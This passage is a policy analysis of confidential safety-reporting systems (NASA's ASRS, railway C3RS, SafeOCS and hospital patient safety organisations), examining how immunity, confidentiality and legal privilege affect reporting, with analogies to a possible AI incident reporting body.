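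NASA already had researchers studying human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish pilots. NASA and the FAA signed an agreement in August 1975, and NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976. The main aviation organisations would not recommend the system to their members until the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database. The design therefore gave some protection to airlines and manufacturers as well as to pilots.

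### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes his own report in *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay about a proposed AI reporting system. He had briefly entered restricted airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so he mistook an instruction to stay clear for permission to enter. Nobody was hurt, but the same confusion could easily happen to another pilot.

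Pilots report on a form with a detachable strip that carries their name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the name still attached, and inform the FAA in both cases. No other report leaves NASA with a name on it. Staff also look for urgent hazards, but not for violations of FAA rules.

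An analyst, usually a retired pilot or controller, then reads the report and phones the reporter if something is unclear. According to Eisenbraun, about 16% of reports in 1979 needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters, so they discussed roughly one report in nine with the person who sent it.

The analyst removes anything that could identify the reporter. NASA stamps the identification strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, keeping no copy. In the early years, NASA aimed to finish de-identification within 72 hours, and it destroyed the original report after 45 days. After that, NASA has very little to give anyone who demands a name, but analysts also can't go back to the reporter with later questions.

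The report then goes into a database, which analysts search for patterns. If a problem looks dangerous and fixable, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it. At Las Vegas, for instance, a controller assigned a pilot an altitude of 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of its kind, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. NASA also publishes reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter, so a pilot at one airline can read about a mistake at another.

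Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. It can't order anyone to act on an alert. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how ASRS analysts noticed that pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The information did not reach the right people at the FAA, and the agency took no action until this kind of turbulence had contributed to several accidents. United's warning in 1974 had failed in much the same way, before there was a neutral intermediary.

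### What filing protects a pilot from

A regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. The FAA may still hear about a violation from somebody else, such as the controller who watched it happen. The waiver deals with that situation. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

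- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence or qualification;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA waives only the penalty. It can still investigate and record a finding of violation, and that finding makes the person ineligible for another waiver for five years. The stamped strip is proof of filing, so pilots don't have to reveal that they reported unless they choose to claim the waiver.

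The ten-day filing period used to start on the date of the violation. According to AOPA, pilots often first heard of a problem when an inspector called several weeks after the flight, when it was too late to file. Many FAA officials accepted late reports in such cases, and the agency later made that practice official. In an AI reporting law, the phrase "should have known" would stop a firm from gaining time by failing to escalate what its staff had seen.

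Because the FAA doesn't see the report, the waiver helps a pilot only if the agency learns of the violation some other way. Suppose a pilot considers a suspension 40 times as bad as the time and trouble of filing. Without the waiver, filing does nothing to reduce the risk of suspension, so only a pilot who cares about safety would file. With the waiver, a purely selfish pilot would file whenever the chance of detection is above 1 in 40. The incentive is strongest for violations that others probably saw.

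Kaplow and Shavell's model roughly implies that self-reporting should reduce the penalty less when the authority is already likely to find out. ASRS instead gives the full waiver even to a pilot whose mistake a controller saw, as long as the pilot files on time.

### The attempt to end the waiver

Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, objected to this in March 1979 and proposed abolishing the waiver but keeping the confidentiality. The original waiver was much broader than today's, because one report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not filed. Bond said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also said that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA completed 324.

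Pilots' and controllers' organisations opposed him, as did John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA. Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within the required 45 days whether a report existed. In those cases the waiver applied automatically.

They reached a compromise that year. The waiver now covered only the person who filed, and only if the FAA had not found them in violation since the programme began in 1975. Reporters had to prove they had filed, but the filing deadline moved from five days to ten. The FAA would also complete its investigations instead of dropping them when it learned of a report.

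Throughout the dispute, NASA kept the names confidential, and the FAA wrote the ban on using the reports into its regulations. But the FAA controlled the waiver, so NASA could not stop the agency from narrowing it. Pressure from Congress and the aviation organisations preserved the rest of the waiver. An AI intermediary would be in a similar position if its safe harbour depended on a regulator's policy, since keeping the reports secret would not stop the regulator from changing that policy.

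### Immunity and the choice of recipient

Pilots have faced several combinations of recipient and protection since 1968. None of the changes isolates NASA's role completely.

| Programme | Recipient | Protection from penalties | Volume of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions, 1968–1971 | FAA | Everyone involved | Enough for a study in 1969 |
| Near collisions, from 1972 | FAA | None | Fell sharply, according to testimony in 1979 |
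| FAA's own programme, 1975 | FAA | If reported within five days | None in the first six months |
| ASRS, 1976–1979 | NASA | Everyone involved | More than 5,000 a year |
| ASRS, since 1979 | NASA | Only the person who files | 106,087 in 2023 |

Before 1968, pilots left many near collisions unreported because they feared punishment, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969). For its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA therefore offered immunity to anyone involved in a reported near collision, at first for one year. It extended the offer until the end of 1971, then continued to invite reports without immunity. The FAA saw no need to continue the offer because later data had confirmed the findings of the 1969 study, according to the agency's official chronology, quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

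Eisenbraun writes that reports then fell dramatically and the programme became useless. This is plausible, but the evidence is poor. He gives no counts, and he cites hearings in 1979 at which opponents of Bond's plan were defending immunity. He also says immunity ended after about a year, whereas the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) confirms that it lasted until 31 December 1971. If the drop was real, it would show that immunity matters when pilots report to the regulator, but it would show nothing about NASA, which was not involved.

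The change from the FAA's programme to ASRS is better evidence that the intermediary increased reporting, because both programmes offered immunity. The FAA's programme received almost no reports, while ASRS averaged about 400 a month from the start, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Eisenbraun puts the increase at roughly tenfold, which is inconsistent with starting from zero, but the earlier number was tiny on either account.

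Several other things changed at the same time. The aviation organisations, which had opposed the FAA's programme, now recommended ASRS to their members, and the database no longer named airlines. One could count the endorsement as part of NASA's effect, since the pilots' union had asked for NASA's involvement. But a regulator that pilots trusted might have won the same endorsement. The FAA had collected enough reports for a study in 1968, before pilots became unhappy with how it used them.

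ASRS also kept growing after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, but these figures are too far apart in time to reveal a temporary drop. The new rule may also have increased the count by itself, as Eisenbraun expected, because each person involved in an incident now had to file separately to get the waiver. If so, a steady number of reports could have hidden a fall in the number of incidents reported.

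Bond's original plan would have been the most informative experiment, because NASA would have received the reports without any waiver being offered. The next best evidence comes from reports for which the waiver had little value. ASRS's defenders said in 1979 that only about 3% of reports concerned FAA enforcement matters. This suggests that most people had other reasons to file, although some may have been unsure whether they had broken a rule and filed to be safe.

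### Who accounts for the growth

NASA now says it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Easier filing probably explains some of this volume. Reporters can file online, and organisations can send copies of their internal reports directly to NASA, so the total may include reports that pilots wrote for their employers.

Reporting has also grown much more among pilots than among controllers. In the first three years, controllers wrote 44.5% of the reports and pilots 47.5%. In February 2026, controllers wrote 266 of 8,846, or 3%. At that month's pace, controllers would file about 3,200 reports a year, compared with more than 2,200 in the late 1970s, and pilots would file about 73,000, roughly thirty times as many as they did then.

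Controllers now get their protection from a separate programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, instead of the ASRS waiver, and presumably send many of their reports there. This fits the idea that people report where reporting benefits them, although the numbers of pilots and controllers have also changed since the 1970s.

### A rough reporting rate from 1978

The dispute over Bond's plan also produced a rough substitute for the second list needed to calculate a reporting rate. When the FAA was pursuing a possible violation, it could ask NASA whether anyone had filed a report. A review of about 3,300 such queries from 1978 found matching reports for 175, or roughly 5%.

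Airline pilots seem to have reported more. Adding the 116 blocked enforcement actions to the 324 completed ones gives 440, and reports existed for at most 26% of them. Burton said that 28% of blocked cases generally were due to the FAA missing its deadline. If that was true of these 116, the share falls to 19%. It would have been somewhat higher if ASRS had existed throughout 1976.

These estimates cover events the FAA already knew about, at a time when the waiver was at its most generous, yet most of the events had no matching report. Some pilots won't have known they had broken a rule, and the figures leave out hazards that involved no violation, which are much of what ASRS is for. Both sides had also picked their numbers to win an argument about enforcement. Still, much seems to have gone unreported despite a trusted recipient and a broad waiver, even though the total number of reports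 was more than twice what the designers had expected.

### What automated surveillance does to reporting

By 1986 the FAA had equipped air traffic control centres with computers that automatically detected when aircraft flew too close together. Such surveillance raises q, the chance of discovery. With the ASRS waiver in place, it should also make pilots more willing to file reports, at least about incidents the computers can detect.

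Tamuz, who studies how organisations learn from accidents, writes that the number of reports changes with people's perceived incentives to file, citing among other works her own 1987 study of computer surveillance and air safety reporting. If reports jump after new monitoring begins, pilots may therefore be filing to protect themselves, even if they are flying no closer together than before.

She also describes how the reports differ. Some are a few lines about, say, a missed altitude, from people who seem to want only the waiver. Others explain in detail how a violation nearly caused an accident. Others describe a danger without mentioning any violation, so the people who filed them had nothing obvious to gain. The waiver brings in a lot of reports, but the most useful ones may come from people who would have filed them anyway.

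Surveillance gives more reliable counts than voluntary reports, but it explains less about causes and detects only events already defined as errors. Tamuz describes a near miss over La Guardia airport that controllers did not report because it fell outside the technical definition of an operational error. Voluntary reports can capture such events when people are free to report anything that seems dangerous.

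AI has much less of this outside surveillance. A reader commenting on CircleID's essay pointed out that controllers can see what aircraft are doing without a report, whereas the public mostly knew nothing about the AI containment failures of 2026 until the companies disclosed them. This weakens the analogy considerably. A waiver like the FAA's would be worth little to a lab whose failures nobody else was likely to discover, even if the lab fully trusted the body receiving its reports.

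### Europe's combination of duty and protection

European Regulation 376/2014 requires people to report certain incidents, allows voluntary reports of others, and protects those who report. *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, notes that the United States has no mandatory scheme of this kind and that ASRS fills part of the gap. Sending a form to NASA does not exempt Americans from making the reports that other rules require.

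The European approach changes the incentive to stay silent. A US pilot who says nothing about a harmless near miss usually risks very little, but under a legal duty to report, silence is itself a violation. This raises D, what a person loses if their silence is exposed. Protection is then needed mainly to keep R, what a person loses by reporting, from rising as well. Britain introduced mandatory reporting in 1976 and has also had a confidential programme similar to ASRS for decades, so the duty to report evidently did not make a confidential channel pointless.

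Comparing the number of reports in Europe and the United States would not show which approach works better. European law requires some reports and defines which events qualify, so a higher count there could reflect a wider legal duty to report rather than greater candour.

### Unverified reports and missing airlines

ASRS reports are self-selected. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify them. The FAA's separate register of near midair collisions has a similar weakness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety*, the register counts any encounter that a pilot believes was a near miss, whatever the distance. Neither collection can show how often such events happen.

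This objection matters less for finding hazards. Two reports were enough to get the procedure at Las Vegas corrected, and a precise accident rate would not have helped. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the growth of ASRS shows intermediaries make people more honest.

Pilots can report the same near collision to the FAA or to NASA, but the two channels differ in protection as well as recipient. Tamuz explains that the FAA can punish pilots on the basis of what they report to it, whereas a report to NASA can qualify them for the waiver. Comparing NASA's reports with the FAA's register would therefore have the same difficulty as the historical comparisons.

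A more serious limitation for AI is that ASRS serves individuals. Its waiver protects a pilot from a fine or suspension but does not protect an airline that admits its own failures. Airlines can disclose those directly to the regulator under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009). ASRS is therefore good evidence about what an engineer at an AI lab might do, but only indirect evidence about what the lab might do.

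ASRS also gives airlines little help with their own problems, because NASA removes the airline's name and nobody can use the database to find faults in one company's training or procedures. In the 1990s American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA set up a programme to find and fix such faults. Pilots report to a committee with members from all three. The FAA issues a reprimand instead of a penalty for an unintentional violation, and the airline can retrain the pilot or rewrite a confusing procedure.

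Under this programme the FAA again receives reports, which pilots had refused to accept in 1975. There is no neutral agency between the parties, and Tamuz credits their cooperation and trust with overcoming the pilots' reluctance. It probably helps that the union has a seat on the committee and can see how the FAA treats pilots who report.

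## Railways and offshore drilling: neutral agencies as custodians

American railways have tried combining a neutral agency with a joint committee. Under the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), workers report to an agency that cannot punish them. The agency removes their names and passes the reports to a committee of managers, union members and a government inspector, who look for the causes of the close calls. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, began testing C3RS in 2007 and paid for a long evaluation of the first four sites. The results suggest that C3RS can prevent some derailments at railways that want it to work. The largest freight railways have mostly stayed out, and their employees can't use it unless the company joins.

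### How C3RS works

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) traces the railway industry's culture of blame partly to a 1908 law. Under that law, injured railway workers must prove that the railway was negligent to win compensation, and the amount depends on how much of the blame falls on each side. Each side therefore has a financial reason to accuse the other instead of working out what happened.

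C3RS operates only where a railway, its unions and the FRA have signed an agreement. Negotiators spent two years on a model agreement, which each railway adapts. Each agreement specifies which events qualify, which workers can report and when a report protects them from discipline. At New Jersey Transit, for example, workers could report events on the company's own track but not on track it shared with Amtrak.

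American pilots can file reports with NASA without their airline's agreement, but railway workers can do so only if their employer has signed an agreement to take part, probably because the employer hands out much of the punishment. The FRA must also waive its rules that would otherwise require railways to withdraw a locomotive engineer's certificate after certain violations, and it agrees not to penalise the railways themselves for reported events.

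The agency that receives the reports, known as the custodian, combines reports about the same event, interviews the workers and removes identifying details. It then sends the result to a peer review team at the railway where the event happened. The team includes an FRA inspector, who may not discuss the details elsewhere. The team recommends changes, and senior managers decide on those that need their approval. Some changes were simple. One railway moved a dumpster because a truck had been blocking the track, and another put a clip in the cab so that crews could keep their paperwork in view.

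### Two ways to keep a secret

The first custodian was the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. As a federal statistical agency, it could hold the reports under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA). This let the bureau keep its data in their original form, compare reports over time and leave some location details in what it sent to the railways. To protect the data, peer review teams kept them in a secure room and mailed a laptop to the bureau once a month to collect new reports.

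NASA became the custodian for Amtrak in 2011 and later for all the sites. It considered using CIPSEA but thought the act would restrict the sharing of safety lessons, and it doubted that a law about statistical data covered voluntary reports. Instead, it strips out identifying information and destroys the original reports, much as it does in aviation.

At least one freight railway preferred the earlier arrangement. According to Ranney and colleagues, it left C3RS after the pilot partly because it did not believe NASA's national database would keep the company and its workers anonymous.

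### Protection from discipline and confidentiality

Some events are hard to hide from managers, such as a train damaging a switch by running through it when it is set the wrong way. To get protection from discipline for these events, the crew must promptly tell a manager as well as file a report with the custodian. Other events, such as briefly going too fast, may leave no obvious sign, and workers can report them without telling the railway who they are.

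At three of the pilot sites, workers filed 720 reports about events they had also disclosed to the railway and 910 about events they had disclosed only to the custodian. Ranney and colleagues conclude that the railways would not otherwise have known about the 910. These numbers help separate two incentives that are hard to distinguish in aviation, confidentiality and protection from discipline. Confidentiality cannot explain the 720 reports, because managers already knew who was involved, so workers probably filed them mainly for protection from discipline. Confidentiality probably mattered more for the 910, although some workers may have filed for protection in case the event came out later.

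Better surveillance can change this balance. Once railways installed positive train control, an automated safety system, managers could see speeding they would previously have missed. Railways then had to revise their agreements to clarify how C3RS applied to these events, according to *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024).

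### Results at the first four sites

Ranney and colleagues studied each site for about five years, using interviews, surveys and company records. They compared safety before and during C3RS, and for two sites they also had data from places without it. The sites asked not to be named in the results.

| Site | Reports per 100 eligible workers a month | Derailments | Comparison group | After the pilot |
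|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, freight | 1.37, later 0.87 | Those due to human factors fell 41% | Similar location on the same railway; no change | Left later |
| 2, passenger | 0.75, later 0.45 | Those related to damaged switches fell 30% during heavy use of C3RS | None | Stayed |
| 3, passenger | 0.57, later 0.80 | Fell 20%, not statistically significant | None | Stayed |
| 4, freight | 3.10 | No significant improvement | Parts of the same region without C3RS | Left |

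Site 1 has the best evidence because it has a comparison group, and the 41% figure adjusts for changes in traffic. But Site 1 started another large safety programme around the second year of C3RS, and the evaluators had chosen a comparison location without a competing programme. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the other programme.

Interviewees at Site 2 gave a convincing explanation for the fall in derailments. To avoid punishment, crews used to repair damaged switches themselves, often badly, and a later train could derail. Once they were protected from discipline, they told their supervisors, who could get qualified staff to make the repairs. When workers stopped reporting damaged switches to C3RS, derailments returned to roughly their old level. The evaluators adjusted for snowfall, but they could not rule out that good relations with management led workers both to report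 more and to take more care.

Recorded switch damage rose at Site 2, which gave some people a bad impression of C3RS. But derailments fell, and they are much harder to conceal than damaged switches, so the rise more likely came from more candid reporting than from more damage. The evaluation had no independent count of close calls, so the share that workers reported is unknown.

Site 4 shows why the number of reports is a poor measure of success. Its workers filed far more reports per person than workers elsewhere, but many of the reports had too little detail for the team to find a cause. Workers treated C3RS as a way to escape punishment, and the union did not help carry out changes. Managers introduced a harsher discipline system, and one worker lost six months of work over an offence related to his report.

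Disciplinary hearings fell by 39% at Site 3. The railway avoided 89 hearings, which staff estimated would have cost about $10,000 each. Interviewees at Site 1 estimated a fall of about 90%. These falls are weak evidence of better behaviour, because C3RS exempts many reporters from discipline by design, but they show that the railways saved money.

### How far volunteers weaken the evidence

The team setting up C3RS spent several years recruiting railways. Four agreed and three attempts failed. The team looked for railways with high interest and enough trust between managers and unions to begin negotiating an agreement. The results therefore come from railways that were unusually willing to try C3RS, and a company that joins under political pressure might get much less from it.

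This matters less for the comparisons over time, which measure each site against its own past. But if a railway volunteered after an unusually bad period, its record might have improved anyway. The evaluators' methods also allowed them to start the "after" period at a date when interviewees said safety had improved, which makes an improvement easier to find.

Staff from the Volpe Center, a research centre in the Department of Transportation, worked on both setting up C3RS and evaluating it, though in separate teams. An outside statistician reviewed the analysis.

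### More railways, but no clearer result

By December 2024, 25 railways were taking part. FRA staff compared their accident rates with those of other railways. Multer and colleagues report that participants had lower rates in some cases but not consistently over time, and that the comparison could not account for other safety measures. Most railways did not formally track whether their changes had worked.

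In the C3RS pilot, derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three of the four sites, and only the 20% decline could have been due to chance. These evaluations don't support the broader claim, reported by CBS News, that studies show C3RS reduced accidents by approximately 20%.

Reports fell by 64% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced train services and many experienced employees left. By May 2024, the number of reports had not returned to its 2018 peak, even though more railways had joined the reporting system. Because fewer trains were running, the initial fall does not necessarily mean that workers became less candid.

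Confidentiality also delays reports. A peer review team may wait 30 to 90 days for a report, partly because NASA holds each one for at least 30 days to make its author harder to identify. NASA can warn a railway about an urgent hazard sooner, but this can still take up to five days. When NASA phones for more detail, only about 50% to 60% of reporters respond.

At very small railways, managers can often guess who wrote a report from the time of day or the type of job. The FRA has responded with a trial in which people from outside the railway review the reports. Even AI labs with thousands of employees could have the same problem, since only a handful may have worked on a particular test.

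### Why the large freight railways stayed out

Both freight railways in the original pilot withdrew. One distrusted NASA's database. The other, Site 4, wanted to protect workers from discipline only if everyone in the crew filed a report, so that the accounts would be more complete. The local union supported this but national union leaders did not, and the parties could not agree on new terms.

In 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and released toxic gas. In March of that year, all seven major freight railways committed to joining C3RS, and a union leader welcomed the news, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. Joining was voluntary, and the railways still had to agree terms with the unions and the FRA.

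One dispute was over whether the railways could discipline a worker who reported the same violation more than once in five years. The railways wanted that option, and their trade group said that aviation had such a rule, according to Fortune (2024). This is only loosely true, because a pilot loses the FAA's waiver after an earlier finding of violation, not after an earlier report. A railway rule that counted reports could discourage workers from disclosing a recurring problem, which the peer review team would want to know about.

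Norfolk Southern signed a one-year agreement with the FRA and two unions, including SMART-TD, on 15 February 2024, according to SMART-TD's *Joint pilot program encourages railroaders to confidentially report safety concerns* (2024). The U.S. Department of Transportation named Atlanta, Elkhart in Indiana and Roanoke in Virginia as the three trial locations. BNSF, another large freight railway, also launched a trial. Supply & Demand Chain Executive quotes the dispatchers' union describing its own work with both companies.

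Multer and colleagues mention a trial, at an unnamed large freight railway, of a limit on how many reports workers can file about events managers already know about. The limit is a compromise between the unions, which want workers protected, and the railways, which fear that workers will use C3RS to avoid punishment.

By September 2025, none of the largest freight railways had fully joined C3RS, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). CBS News reported that a federal working group set up to negotiate their participation had recently disbanded. The railways complained that C3RS was cumbersome and no better than their internal systems. Unions have long countered that workers are reluctant to use company hotlines because they fear retaliation.

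The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (July 2026) still describes a trial at one large, unnamed freight railway. The trial covered engineers and conductors at three terminals for 12 months, later extended to about 18. Many workers did not trust the promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline. The railway had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had some reason to doubt that this one would last. The evaluation does not report any effect on safety and leaves open what the railway will do when the trial ends.

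Even when workers did report, the lessons were not always shared more widely. The team at one terminal replaced some outdated terminology and agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it did not recommend a wider change. GAO, Congress's audit office, has also criticised how the FRA and NASA communicate safety information from C3RS to the industry.

Multer and colleagues suggest that the FRA consider an airline model in which workers report directly to the company. Managers would hear about hazards sooner and could ask the worker for more detail. But workers would have to trust their employer, and a lack of that trust was a large part of the reason for using NASA.

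The freight railways' record is a warning for AI labs that might promise to join a reporting body after a serious incident. A promise without a deadline or agreed terms is easy to make, and public pressure may fade before negotiations finish.

### Meeting a legal duty through a custodian

C3RS does not replace mandatory reporting. Railways must still tell the FRA about accidents above its reporting threshold, and a crew that damages a switch must still tell a manager to qualify for protection.

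Offshore oil and gas companies have a different arrangement, called SafeOCS. The law requires them to report certain equipment failures, and they can comply by reporting to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. An intermediary can therefore collect mandatory reports as well as offer a voluntary alternative to them.

As in European aviation, the duty to report makes it riskier for a company to stay silent, while protection can limit the harm it suffers from reporting. But if a custodian keeps the reports from the regulator, the regulator may struggle to tell which companies aren't filing them. A receipt like the one NASA gives pilots would help. An inspector who found a failed part or a misbehaving AI model could ask for the receipt as proof that the company had reported the event, without asking to see the report.

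## Hospitals: patient safety organisations and legal privilege

American hospitals can send reports about medical errors to private bodies called patient safety organisations (PSOs), and a 2005 federal law keeps many of those reports out of court. Unreported harm can also be estimated directly for hospitals, unlike for aviation and rail. A patient's medical record often shows harm even if nobody reported it, so reviewers can find harmful events in the records and ask the hospitals whether they knew about them. In the two national studies that did this, hospitals had missed so many events that even an intermediary they fully trusted would have heard about only a minority of them, or at best about half.

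### Checking incident reports against medical records

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Coders and nurses screened their records for signs of harm, and the reviewers also picked out patients who had returned to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read the records of 420 cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed someone. They classed 128 as serious, for example because they prolonged the hospital stay or caused permanent harm or death. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting damage. Not all of the events were mistakes, since some of the harm was unavoidable.

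The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their own incident reporting systems had captured each event. All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system. These systems had captured 40 of the 293 events covered by the replies, or about 14%.

The inspector general repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
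| Harmful events in their records | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Events the hospitals had captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Events with no clear answer | None | 16% |

Hospitals definitely missed 49% of the patient harm events in the second sample of HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Whether they captured another 16% was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, so the true capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

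This is much higher than 14%, but the two studies counted different things. The first covered incident reporting systems, which rely mostly on staff to file reports. The second also included other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals had flagged 54% of their captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. Hospitals may have become better at looking for harm without nurses and doctors becoming more willing to report it.

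Both rates could be too low. Hospitals answered the first survey two years after the events and the second about five years after, and some had kept poor records. HHS OIG also acknowledges that fear of liability may have led some hospitals to withhold reports from its investigators. The rates could also be too high, because reviewers could find only harm that appeared in the medical record. Neither study covered near misses, so this work does not show what share of them hospitals report.

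In the first study, staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, and capture rates for serious and temporary harm did not differ significantly in statistical terms. The second study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events. A register with many serious reports may therefore still be missing most of the serious events.

### Why staff did not report

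Hospital administrators told the inspector general why they thought each event in the first study had gone unreported. For 62% of all events, they said staff had probably not considered the event reportable, for instance because the patient had suffered a known side effect or nobody had made an obvious error. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported. If staff had reported all of those, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%.

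These explanations come from administrators, who may not know that a nurse was afraid of being blamed, or may not want to say so. But the pattern of reports supports their explanations. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Fear alone would not explain this difference, because a nurse could easily be blamed for a fall. Hospitals train staff to report falls, and falls are easy to notice.

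None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report. They told staff to report any harm, which left each person to decide what counted as harm. In the later study, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm. They could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget, and they identified only 8% as events that the hospital's systems should have caught.

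The inspector general recommended a list of potentially reportable events in 2012. In 2025 it was still asking federal agencies to agree on common definitions of harm, a recommendation its tracker lists as not yet implemented. It also asked Medicare to have hospital inspectors prioritise checking how hospitals track harm, but closed that recommendation in November 2025 even though Medicare had not carried it out.

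Confidentiality can't do much for events that staff don't recognise.

### How a report becomes privileged

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. The Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, had called for a national system for reporting and learning from medical errors, but hospitals feared that patients' lawyers would use their reports against them. The Act addressed this fear by giving the reports legal privilege, which keeps them out of court proceedings.

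A patient safety organisation (PSO) collects reports from hospitals and other providers, analyses them and advises on how to prevent similar events. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, keeps the official list of PSOs. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), insurers, regulators and accreditors cannot be PSOs. Hospitals choose whether to join one and what to send it.

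PSOs are less independent of the people who report to them than NASA is of pilots. They receive no federal funding for this work, must hold contracts with at least two providers in every two-year period to stay listed, and can lose members that dislike their advice. In a survey for HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), 25 of the 74 PSOs that replied were health care providers or had a parent company that was.

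The Act protects what it calls patient safety work product. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a drug. The medical record shows the dose and the patient's reaction. The hospital then writes an analysis of how the mistake happened in order to send it to a PSO, and sends it. The analysis is work product, and so is anything the PSO writes in response. With limited exceptions, the patient's lawyers can't subpoena these documents, a disciplinary board can't demand them, and nobody can get them through a freedom of information request.

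The privilege does not cover the medical record, billing and discharge information, or other original records. The patient can therefore still sue and prove that the dose was wrong. But the hospital's own account of why the error happened stays hidden, even though it could be the most damaging document in the case.

The privilege stops a report from worsening the hospital's legal position but does not reduce the penalty for the mistake, so it is a narrower benefit than the waiver American pilots get from the aviation regulator. A hospital that would never have written the analysis gains nothing in court by writing it, so its reason to take part has to be what it learns.

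### Courts and state reporting laws

Many states require hospitals to report certain kinds of harm, usually the most serious. In October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia had such requirements, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). A report to a PSO does not satisfy these laws. If a hospital sends the same report to a PSO and the state, it has written the report partly for the state, and courts have had to decide whether the federal privilege still applies.

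In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the Act does not protect reports that a hospital creates to comply with state law. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). The US Supreme Court declined to review either case, so no single national interpretation emerged.

Other rulings have been more favourable to hospitals and pharmacies. An Illinois appeals court protected a pharmacy chain's incident reports in 2012. In 2016 the Kentucky court held that the privilege covers documents a provider creates solely to report to a PSO. It added that providers may keep other information in the same internal system but must still make the reports that state and federal law require. Under similar guidance that HHS issued that year, information prepared for any purpose other than reporting to a PSO is not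 work product.

There is a good argument for the narrow reading, because without it a hospital could send a PSO a copy of a report that the state had demanded and then refuse to show the report to the injured patient. Experts at a patient safety advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may already be misusing the privilege to avoid accountability. OIG presents this as an allegation and does not estimate how often it happens.

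But under the narrow reading, each new state reporting duty can also reduce what the privilege covers. If a state starts requiring reports on medication errors, a hospital's existing reports on those errors may lose their protection. A careful hospital could write a bare factual account for the state and a candid analysis for its PSO, but it would have to do the paperwork twice. Offshore oil companies avoid this problem because a single report to SafeOCS satisfies their legal duty.

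Hospitals also have to decide what to write before a court has ruled on whether it is privileged. One PSO told HHS OIG that some hospitals in Florida do not report patient safety information because they are unsure the privilege will protect it. This is some of the most direct evidence that privilege affects reporting, though it is one organisation's account and comes from a state where the courts had weakened the protection.

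### Who joins a PSO and who stays out

The inspector general surveyed a random sample of general hospitals in 2018 for its 2019 report, and 474 (79%) replied. It estimated that 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO. Most of those had done so for five years or less, although PSOs had been operating for about a decade.

About 97% of hospitals that had joined a PSO said they found the relationship valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped prevent harm. One hospital learned of a faulty medical device from its PSO, then found and fixed its own. But hospitals that got nothing out of a PSO could leave, so those surveyed were mostly satisfied members, and the inspector general did not verify their answers. The survey is a much weaker measure of safety than the derailment figures from the railways.

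The privilege evidently helped recruitment, since 83% of members called it a very important reason for joining. An even larger share, 94%, said the same of the chance to improve patient safety. Half the members said that uncertainty about the privilege was a challenge, and about a quarter called it a major one.

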